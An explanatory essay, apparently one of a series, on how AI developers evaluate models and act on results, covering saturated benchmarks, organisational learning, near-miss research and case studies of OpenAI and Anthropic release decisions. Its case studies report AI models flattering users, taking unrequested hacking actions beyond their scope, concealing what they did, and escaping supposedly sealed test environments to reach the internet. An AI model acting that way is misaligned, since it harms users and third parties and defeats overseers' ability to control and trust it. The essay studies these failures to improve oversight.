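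The office agent's developer could do the same, for example by having the trial result expire after six months, or sooner if the agent gets a new underlying AI model, gains access to another kind of data or moves to a new type of customer. If the result had only an expiry date, the developer could still rely on it the day after giving the agent access to payments. The date is still needed because the way people use the agent can change gradually without meeting any of the conditions.

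### When tests stop registering gains

A test is *saturated* when the best AI models score close to the maximum. A new model would then score near 100% whether it was slightly better than the last one or far better, so the result doesn't change the credibility weights on those two hypotheses. It still shows that the model can do the tasks, but not how much further its ability goes, so nobody can use it to calculate a margin below a higher threshold.

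By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of their ability to work independently. Its Risk Report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, according to METR's review. METR concluded in May that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's finding of very low risk. It agreed with the finding because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer more detailed answer options and look for earlier signs of progress.

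The August report covered Model 2, an internal AI model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports. Anthropic said this was because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Lower confidence is the right response to a saturated test, because a developer that kept reporting the same score with the same confidence would be treating a limit of the test as a limit of the AI model.

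Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, measures whether AI models can find the root causes of problems that its staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The two measures suggest different rates of progress towards the threshold.

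CoBench has room for higher scores but a short history. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which keeps the test difficult but makes that model's score lower than it would be on a fresh sample of problems. Part of a later model's apparent lead over Mythos Preview could come from this selection. Scoring all the models on problems chosen without using any of their results would avoid this bias.

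### Changing a test without breaking the series

A developer that never changes its tests will eventually find them saturated, leaked or irrelevant. If it replaces them all at once, it can no longer tell whether the new AI model is better than the old one. Lindenmayer and Likens's adaptive monitoring, in which the questions change as the conceptual model does, offers a way to avoid both problems. For AI tests, this means keeping a small core of measures unchanged, running the old and new tests side by side for a while, and scoring some older AI models on the new test.

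Suppose the office agent's developer has been testing each agent in 4,000 situations where it could overstep. The developer now writes a harder set, with messier folders and vaguer instructions. All the figures are invented.

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 unauthorised actions (1%) | 80 (2%) |
| New agent | Not tested | 40 (1%) |

On the new set, the new agent oversteps half as often as the old one. Without the old agent's result on that set, the developer would compare 1% with 1% and conclude that nothing had improved. Zhang and Esposito used similar reasoning when they had two reviewers score parts of the same batches. The developer should also test the new agent on the old set, because the harder openings might affect the two agents differently. If the new agent overstepped as often as the old one on the old set, its improvement would be limited to messy tasks.

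METR kept its series comparable when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the original series, which covers models from 2019 to November 2025, next to the current one. METR also publishes its raw data and analysis code. Because the pass and fail records still existed, METR could correct the March mistake for every model without running any of them again. Keeping such records is probably the cheapest protection available, but it works only for errors in the analysis. If the tasks were faulty, someone would have to repeat the tests.

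In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the software and raised the limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version so that readers won't mistake the upgrade for progress by the models. Older models that Epoch did not re-run are missing from that graph.

Re-scoring older AI models to maintain continuity can be expensive. ARC Prize's published costs for Astra total about $360,000 for six reasoning settings in each of the two set-ups. One setting in each, at maximum reasoning, cost about $43,000. Older models would cost different amounts, but re-scoring even five at a similar price would take over $200,000. Human review is expensive too. OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 reviews by experienced engineers to check little more than a quarter of one benchmark.

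Re-scoring also requires access to the old AI model. The developer has to store its weights, along with the tools and instructions it used in testing, and an outside evaluator can no longer re-score the model once the developer withdraws access. Keeping the same core tasks for years gives them more time to leak into training data, so they have to stay private, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Even private tasks become less useful once models can solve nearly all of them. METR reported in February 2026 that its enlarged task set was already nearly saturated, a month after releasing it.

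A developer with little money could keep a private core set of perhaps a few dozen tasks, store every transcript and re-score only the last two AI models whenever it changes a test. It would lose the long-term trend but could still compare the model it is about to release with the one its customers already use. A regulator that sets thresholds years ahead needs the longer series of results and has more reason to pay for it.

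## Why organisations collect results and do not act on them

A valid and current result changes nothing if the people who receive it carry on as before. The two-results test assumes that an organisation will act on each result as planned. Organisational researchers have found many reasons why it might not. A few involve bad faith, but most can affect a team that wants to learn.

### Correcting an action or questioning its assumptions

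Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, in *Organizational Learning* (1978), described two ways of responding to an error. In *single-loop learning*, people change what they do until the outcome meets their existing standard. In *double-loop learning*, they also reconsider the standard or the assumptions behind it. Argyris often compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heating on and off to keep a room at a set temperature. Asking whether that temperature is right would be the start of double-loop learning.

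Suppose the office agent deletes a file outside its task during a test. The developer adds an instruction forbidding such deletions and runs the test again, and the agent passes. That fix may be enough. But if customers keep losing files while the agent keeps passing, another instruction probably won't help, because the developer has wrongly assumed that the test resembles customers' work. A developer that only fixes the failures its tests find could raise its scores for years without discovering this.

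Argyris thought that people avoid double-loop learning largely because it embarrasses or threatens someone. In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), he described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product before dropping it. At least five employees had known six years earlier that it was a failure, including three plant managers who dealt with its production problems every day. Senior managers were already enthusiastic about the product, and middle managers softened the bad news as they passed it up.

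Argyris and Schön observed that the rules people say they follow often differ from the rules an observer would infer from their behaviour. An evaluation programme can check for this difference by comparing its written decision rules with the decisions that followed. Their evidence came mostly from case studies and consulting work, so it shows how warnings get lost but not how often.

### False lessons from success

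An organisation can learn the wrong lesson even when everyone speaks openly. In their review *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March argued that almost any routine seems to work when times are good or targets are low. People then become confident in practices that had little to do with the outcome. Levitt and March called this *superstitious learning*.

A developer might release six AI models without a serious incident and credit its evaluations. If the evaluations had no effect and each release carried a 10% chance of a serious incident, the chance of six clean releases would be 53%. If the evaluations halved the risk to 5%, that chance would be 74%. The clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with evaluations that halve the risk as with evaluations that have no effect.

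Levitt and March also described the *competency trap*, in which an organisation has practised an inferior procedure so much that a better but unfamiliar one performs worse at first. This may be one reason a team that can run an old benchmark in an afternoon keeps using it after it has stopped being informative.

Serious failures are rare, so organisations often have to learn from one event or none. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested examining each event in much more detail, asking people with different interests to interpret it, and studying events that nearly happened or could have happened. After a single incident, an AI developer could ask who noticed it, how long that took and what would have happened if nobody had.

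With this approach, people may agree on a convincing story that is wrong. Anthropic's first explanation of its hacking incidents was convincing until the company ran experiments that contradicted it. March, Sproull and Tamuz were also unsure what people should conclude from a near miss. When two aircraft almost collide, the pilots have evidence both that collisions can happen and that the system prevents them.

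### Whether a lucky escape makes people careful

Psychologists have since tested how people interpret near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, avoided failure only by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

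In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and chose between safer and riskier plans. Everyone saw the same data on the chance of wheel damage, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only some participants an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier plans more often.

That could have been reasonable, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, showing managers the correct statistics may not be enough to make them more careful.

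The two readings of a near miss can differ widely, as in the case of the office agent. Suppose 1 in 10 unauthorised actions causes lasting damage, and the agent's first 5,000 tasks produce three unauthorised actions but no damage.

- A manager who counts only lasting damage sees a clean record, and raises the credibility weight of hypothesis A from 0.5 to 0.61.
- A manager who counts every unauthorised action raises hypothesis B to 0.92.

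The three escapes suggest that damage may follow less often than the developer thought. If the 1 in 10 figure came from ten earlier cases, adding three harmless ones lowers it to 1 in 13. But the evidence that unauthorised actions are common outweighs this. Expected lasting damage rises from 5.5 to about 7.1 cases per 100,000 tasks, so a careful manager should be more worried after the escapes.

Experts, like other people, seem to make the mistake of taking fewer precautions after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises a 2011 study in which members of the public and specialists in risk or natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy. People in both groups bought less if they had been through a near miss, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

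Some near misses have the opposite effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) describe experiments about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these *resilient* and *vulnerable* near misses. Visible signs of harm make people more likely to see a near miss as vulnerable.

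Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, then examined why people take fewer precautions after a harmless near miss. Participants facing a hurricane read about an earlier near miss that did no harm, one with obvious bad consequences, or neither. Those who read about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. The information made them more optimistic, which accounted for the effect, but it did not change their general appetite for risk.

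Evidence from real storms is less clear. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as the storm approached in 2019. Only 12% of those contacted agreed to take part. The storm missed Florida, and 255 of the same people, surveyed again several months later, were less worried about flooding. But it makes sense to worry less once a storm has gone, and the survey had no comparison group that had never been threatened. In an older study that Dillon describes, people in South Carolina who had evacuated unnecessarily for one hurricane in 1996 gave that experience little weight when the next one came.

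Together, the experiments suggest that near misses often make people less cautious, and that the way someone describes the event can reverse this. Suppose the office agent sends a medical file to a stranger, but the address contains a typing error and the message bounces. An incident report could truthfully record either "no data disclosed" or that only a typing error prevented a disclosure. The experiments suggest that readers of the second version would take more precautions. Nobody has tested this on the staff of an AI developer.

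An incident report should record whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm. Tinsley and colleagues limit near misses to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. If a monitor blocks a harmful message as designed, the developer has some evidence that the monitor works, which they would not have if a typing error had stopped the message.

Leaders may also influence what their staff notice. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study which found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project. NASA did not assign that emphasis at random, so other changes at the agency could explain part of the difference.

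### Information gathered for show

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather much more information than they use. Much of it arrives after people have effectively made the decision. Managers ignore the reports they have, ask for more, and complain that they know too little.

Feldman and March argued that organisations collect information they don't use partly because of incentives. A manager who makes a bad decision without looking for evidence is likely to be blamed, but few managers get into trouble for commissioning an unnecessary report. The person who requests information also often doesn't pay for it. Feldman and March added that people treat having information as a sign of competence, so a manager gains from being seen to gather it even if it doesn't influence the decision.

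Information that an organisation does not act on is not necessarily wasted, because organisations also gather information in case something unexpected turns up, much as ecologists do in surveillance monitoring. From outside, though, it is hard to tell whether a developer's long evaluation report influenced a release or was only for show. If the developer fixed the release date before the results arrived, and had not written down any result that would have changed it, the evaluation probably had little influence.

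In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss warned against defining the use of research too narrowly. She distinguished seven kinds of use, illustrated here with invented examples involving the office agent.

| Kind of use | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven: a finding suggests something new to develop | A study of shared folders leads to an undo feature that nobody had requested |
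| Problem-solving: someone needs an answer to make a decision | The count of unauthorised actions determines whether the release widens |
| Interactive: the finding is one of many things people discuss | Managers consider the count along with complaints and engineers' opinions |
| Political: people who have already decided use it as ammunition | The sales team quotes the tested rate to defend a launch date |
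| Tactical: the existence of the research matters more than its findings | The company answers complaints by announcing that a study is under way |
| Enlightenment: many findings gradually change how people think | Staff begin to ask how often the agent oversteps when it has an opening |
| Intellectual enterprise: research and policy respond to the same public concerns | Public worry about agents attracts funding for tests, which produce more debate |

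When people ask whether anyone used a study, most mean problem-solving use. Weiss thought this was rare, and that social research probably influenced policy most often through enlightenment, the gradual spread of ideas. She had reservations about enlightenment because nobody checks the quality of ideas that spread this way, and false or outdated findings can spread along with sound ones. She did not object to political use as long as people on every side could see the evidence and nobody distorted it.

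An evaluation that does not change a release can still be useful later, but a developer whose evaluations never change anything can use this as an excuse. One way to limit the excuse is to record each evaluation's intended use beforehand. If a test was meant to solve a particular problem and its results arrive too late to help, it has failed, even if the results improve general understanding.

### How often adaptive management happened in practice

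Adaptive management was supposed to build learning into each decision, but Carl Walters, who developed its mathematics, found that few organisations carried it out. In *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997), he reviewed 25 planning exercises spanning 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which he considered well designed. The others disappeared or turned into endless refinement of computer models.

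Walters found several causes. Building a better ecosystem model was easier than running an experiment, so people did that instead. Managers thought experiments would cost too much or endanger sensitive species. Officials and scientists protected their existing programmes, and people who cared about different parts of an ecosystem disagreed about what to protect. An AI developer could similarly keep improving its tests while putting off deciding how to act on the results.

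Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had never led to an experimental programme, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He now emphasised a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of organising a new programme. Running an experiment requires an official to say publicly that they do not know which policy is best, and few officials want to do that.

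*Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013), by Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer, reports a more systematic search. It found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. These 61 articles covered 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. Even those 13 varied greatly in whether they had a conceptual model, continued monitoring or compared different actions.

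The count of 13 misses some cases. Roux and colleagues note that the review omits strategic adaptive management, the method South Africa's Kruger National Park has used since the 1990s. The people who use it publish little, and Roux and colleagues' search of two large databases found only 38 of the 74 publications they collected. But managers whose programmes failed quietly have even less reason to publish, so a complete count would include more failures as well as more successes.

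Other programmes continue for years but collect too little data for anyone to learn from. *Why most conservation monitoring is, but need not be, a waste of time* (Legg and Nagy, 2006) argues that most such monitoring would probably fail to detect a real change, because nobody worked out the goals, hypotheses and sample size at the start. Legg and Nagy consider the results dangerous because they create an "illusion that something useful has been done". The office agent's 1,000-task trial would create the same illusion, because it would have only a 26% chance of producing a significant result under hypothesis B.

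Legg and Nagy want funders to demand proof of adequate statistical power before paying for a new programme. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and it depends on the kind of significance test that Nichols and Williams think managers should not rely on. An AI developer could instead require each proposed evaluation to pass the two-results test, which the office agent's trial would fail with fewer than about 840 tasks.

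### What kept one programme working

Roux and colleagues describe three groups that used strategic adaptive management under different conditions. Three cases are too few to isolate a cause, but the differences between them suggest possible ones.

South Africa's national parks agency has kept the method going longest. A law that took effect in 2004 required a management plan for every protected area, and the agency adopted the method for all its national parks. It employs its own researchers, who work with managers and pass on findings from universities. Managers and scientists also meet regularly to review what they have learnt. Roux and colleagues credit these arrangements with bringing in money and maintaining a long partnership between scientists and managers.

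In the Eastern Cape, university researchers used the method in the Tsitsa Project, which ran from 2014 to 2022 and aimed to restore land upstream of two proposed dams. In some respects this project was better designed for learning, with monitoring planned and funded from the start, local residents involved and education researchers on the team. It also depended on project grants and on people outside government. After funding cuts and a change in political priorities, the team never fully carried out its plans. Some people saw the project's openness about failure as a threat.

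Australian groups had mixed results. The government has committed more than A$13 billion to recovering water for the rivers of the Murray-Darling Basin, but it still manages this water largely through existing practices, without clear objectives for judging success. In the much smaller Wild Deserts project, the people who manage the land also run the plan. Each year they list their objectives, archive the completed ones and carry the rest forward.

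The South African parks have problems too. Staff found it overwhelming to develop thresholds for every issue, so they avoided it. They also struggled to stop or change old monitoring programmes after the objectives had changed. Legal backing caused problems as well, because auditors checked whether staff had completed the plan's actions. This encouraged managers to choose actions they could certainly complete over actions they would learn from. Roux and colleagues recommend developing thresholds only for the most important objectives.

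The agency also produces quarterly and annual reports, which seem to bring "little if any feedback from higher authorities". Roux and colleagues have the same doubt about the Eastern Cape, where it is unclear whether anyone beyond the project's leaders acted on its reports. Their account is more credible because they report these weaknesses even though they want more people to use the method. The weaknesses also mean that one of the most durable programmes of this kind still produces reports that few people may read.

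### Design features and the evidence for them

This research supports five features of an evaluation programme: a named decision-maker, predictions recorded before the results, a deadline for responding, a lasting record, and reviewers who do not gain from release. The evidence for these features comes mainly from other fields, because most of what outsiders know about how AI developers handle results internally is reported by the developers themselves.

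People need to record their predictions because they may misremember them later. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), they reported that when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A manager who relies on memory could similarly believe that evaluation results confirmed what everyone expected, and so see no reason to change anything.

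Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), examined large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. After researchers began registering that outcome in advance, only 2 of the next 25 did. Medicine changed in other ways over the same period, but some of the earlier successes probably depended on choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

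The strongest evidence is for independent review and comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described the trial, which covered 473 factories, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

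The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much independent payment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Judging an AI model's abilities also takes more interpretation than measuring smoke. Still, an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has much the same arrangement as those factories had before the reform.

The case for deadlines rests mostly on advice rather than evidence, and deadlines can do harm. A deadline prevents what Weiss called tactical use, in which an organisation puts off a decision because a study is never quite finished. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, what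 happens when time runs out matters a great deal. Under the office agent's rule, the release stays limited if nobody decides, so staff who want a wide release have a reason to finish the review, and staff who have doubts are under less pressure to approve a wide release.

No comparable test exists of whether naming a decision-maker helps. The support comes from Walters's failed cases, which had nobody to lead them, and from the advice of practitioners such as Reynolds and colleagues, who consider cultural and organisational obstacles the biggest threat to monitoring programmes. These include short funding cycles, poor cooperation between departments and the habit of letting data pile up without analysis. A named decision-maker can't remove all of them, but staff at least know whom to ask about a result that nobody has acted on.

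Reynolds and colleagues also advise recording each decision and the reasons for it, because people easily forget both. Without such a record, the firm behind Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent could not tell whether its reviews had been worthwhile. For the office agent, the record could have one line per evaluation, listing the prediction, the result, the person responsible, the date of the decision and the action taken. After a few years, the developer could count how many results had changed a release and how many had led to no action.

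## Release decisions by AI developers and the evidence behind them

Outsiders have to reconstruct AI developers' evaluations and decisions from press reports, company posts and *system cards*, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. Enough is public about six decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and November 2026 to examine what the company measured, whether it had stated a rule beforehand, what it did, and what it changed in later evaluations or releases.

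### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas, and encouraged people who were angry or acting on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour reached the public.

Before the release, most of OpenAI's evidence was favourable. Its automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that this one felt slightly off, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

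The A/B test could not have shown whether the update made the assistant better or just more flattering, because people tend to like both. A favourable reaction was about as likely under either hypothesis, so it should hardly have changed the credibility weights. The testers' unease was better evidence. Suppose that 1 update in 10 is too flattering, and that testers object to half of those but to only a tenth of the sound ones. With these invented figures, an objection would raise the probability of excessive flattery from 10% to 36%, which would be enough to justify a few days of testing for flattery before the release.

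OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and thinks this weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Retraining the model would have fixed that one fault. OpenAI also changed its launch process, which is closer to double-loop learning because it meant revising the assumption that a version users prefer is a better one. It said it would now treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an early trial for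 volunteers.

OpenAI reported results from the new tests in the system card for a later release, GPT-5 (August 2025). The main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Early measurements in real use showed that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Many users still preferred GPT-4o, and so many objected when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

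### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided separately whether its staff and the public could use Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. So, for the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's *alignment* (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before making it widely available to staff. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

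A review this short is better at catching common faults than rare ones. If it had covered a hypothetical 10,000 test tasks without a harmful action, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such actions at about 1 in 3,300. Staff who then gave the model a million tasks could still see up to 300 harmful actions. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but also reports problematic actions by early internal versions. Late in the evaluation, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

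In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a public release because it thought general access could help attackers. In April it offered the model only to a small number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work.

No written rule required this restriction, and Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds. A company that looked only at those thresholds could have released the model to everyone. The case is good evidence that a striking result can change a release even when no rule set in advance requires it. Outsiders can learn much less from it about what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to restrict the next model.

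Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons referred to "significantly" helping a weapons team. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models had already passed this threshold on a very literal reading, because they make such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant much more help than that, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this. In one of its trials, people with biology PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic said it would probably revise the threshold's wording, and it did so in May.

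The narrower reading may well match the danger better. However, Anthropic chose between the two readings after it knew the results, which a decision rule written in advance is supposed to prevent.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, was among those that reached outside organisations from test environments wrongly believed to be sealed. The 24-hour review was designed to protect Anthropic's own systems, so a similar review of Mythos 5 could have worked as intended and still missed the danger to outside organisations.

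### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a published threshold to apply to GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework distinguishes High from Critical levels of dangerous capability. Under the April 2025 version, an AI model is at the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as at release, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

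On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Axios reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release.

OpenAI treated this unclear result as a reason for more protection. If it had waited for a definite answer, its staff would have kept using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. But the tests may not have been the only reason for its caution. OpenAI had found in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and later in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

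OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, which suggests that it had prepared the release while it was still deciding on the classification. The classification therefore affected which abilities people could use more than whether they could use the model at all. Most customers were to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company plans to widen access to those capabilities through a programme called Daybreak.

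In OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but results published after the release showed the opposite ranking in a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers that they rely on.

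The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, so its figure does not describe what most customers can do with Astra. The difference from Sol may also reflect ability, because failed attacks would not be counted as completed. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help to show whether Astra is more willing than Sol or just better at hacking. Despite these limits, a regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought that the problem was solved.

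### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. News emerged on 28 September that it had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). There were also concerns about whether the model accurately told users what it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the safety concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

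The two faults make each other worse. If users notice and reverse nine in ten of the office agent's unauthorised actions, one in ten does lasting damage. If the agent conceals half of these actions and users never find out about them, users would reverse only nine in ten of the rest, or 45% of the total. Lasting damage would then be 5.5 times as common, even though the agent took no more unauthorised actions than before.

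In May 2025, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but the company did not publish how often the model failed or what failure rate it would have accepted, so it is hard to say more. OpenAI was also under pressure for other reasons. In September it had delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

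In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), independent researchers mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do in groups.

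Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and more information about how OpenAI had made its decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem may not fix its cause. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, a better score on the same test would therefore be weak evidence that the cause had been fixed. OpenAI would need to show that the model also behaves well on tasks not used in the correction.

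Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks that companies' discussion of a slowdown has so far brought little change, and that governments need to set enforceable limits.

### Anthropic's "Model 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic said that it had no plans to release its internal Model 2. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. If that is right, the decision to withhold this stronger model was not a sign of restraint and was not informed by the evaluations, since no test result would have led to a public release.

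They could still inform the decision about internal use. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 heavily for programming, agentic tasks and generating data. In its August risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent hacking incidents. It did not withdraw Model 2 from staff or broadly slow development in response to the higher estimate or the saturation of some of its tests.

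This internal use may matter more to a competitor or a regulator than the lack of a public release. An analyst quoted by Axios argued that if other leading companies slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably be the first to develop AI with general human-level abilities.

### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, but news reports differed on what the company was delaying for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says it was the release of its latest model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says it was *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for the next model. Scripps News also says pretraining was delayed and treats the pause in releases separately.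 The wording that Tech Trenches quotes from Amodei's essay supports this account.

Anthropic had in fact held back four things.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason it gave | When the hold ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The filters that detect misuse fell short of the standard it wants for more capable models | When the filters are good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | No date announced |
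| Pretraining of the next model | It wanted better security and alignment before starting | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on improving later models | It wanted to try out a limit on how fast AI can help to build its successors | 14 days after training |

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. The pause in general releases has a clearer link to evidence, because Anthropic had found in tests that its filters were not good enough. It would presumably have released the models if the filters had met its standard, so the tests informed the decision. Anthropic has not published that standard, so outsiders cannot check the result against it.

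Anthropic's delay to pretraining is more a precaution than a response to a test, and the company is using the time to strengthen its defences and its training data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (2026) that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects and that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These figures measure effort more than safety. Anthropic would also need to say how many serious problems may remain, or which attacks its new computing clusters must resist, before pretraining can begin if the January review is to work as a decision rule.

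A waiting period is useful for evaluation only if a finding made during it could extend it. Anthropic exempts research on safety, security and alignment from its 14-day wait, so its staff can study the new model during that time. In its announcement, Anthropic did not identify any finding that would keep the model out of other research for longer than 14 days.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants legislation to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model and to let a qualified agency extend that wait. But he describes the measures at his own company, Anthropic, as experiments and not as permanent commitments. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

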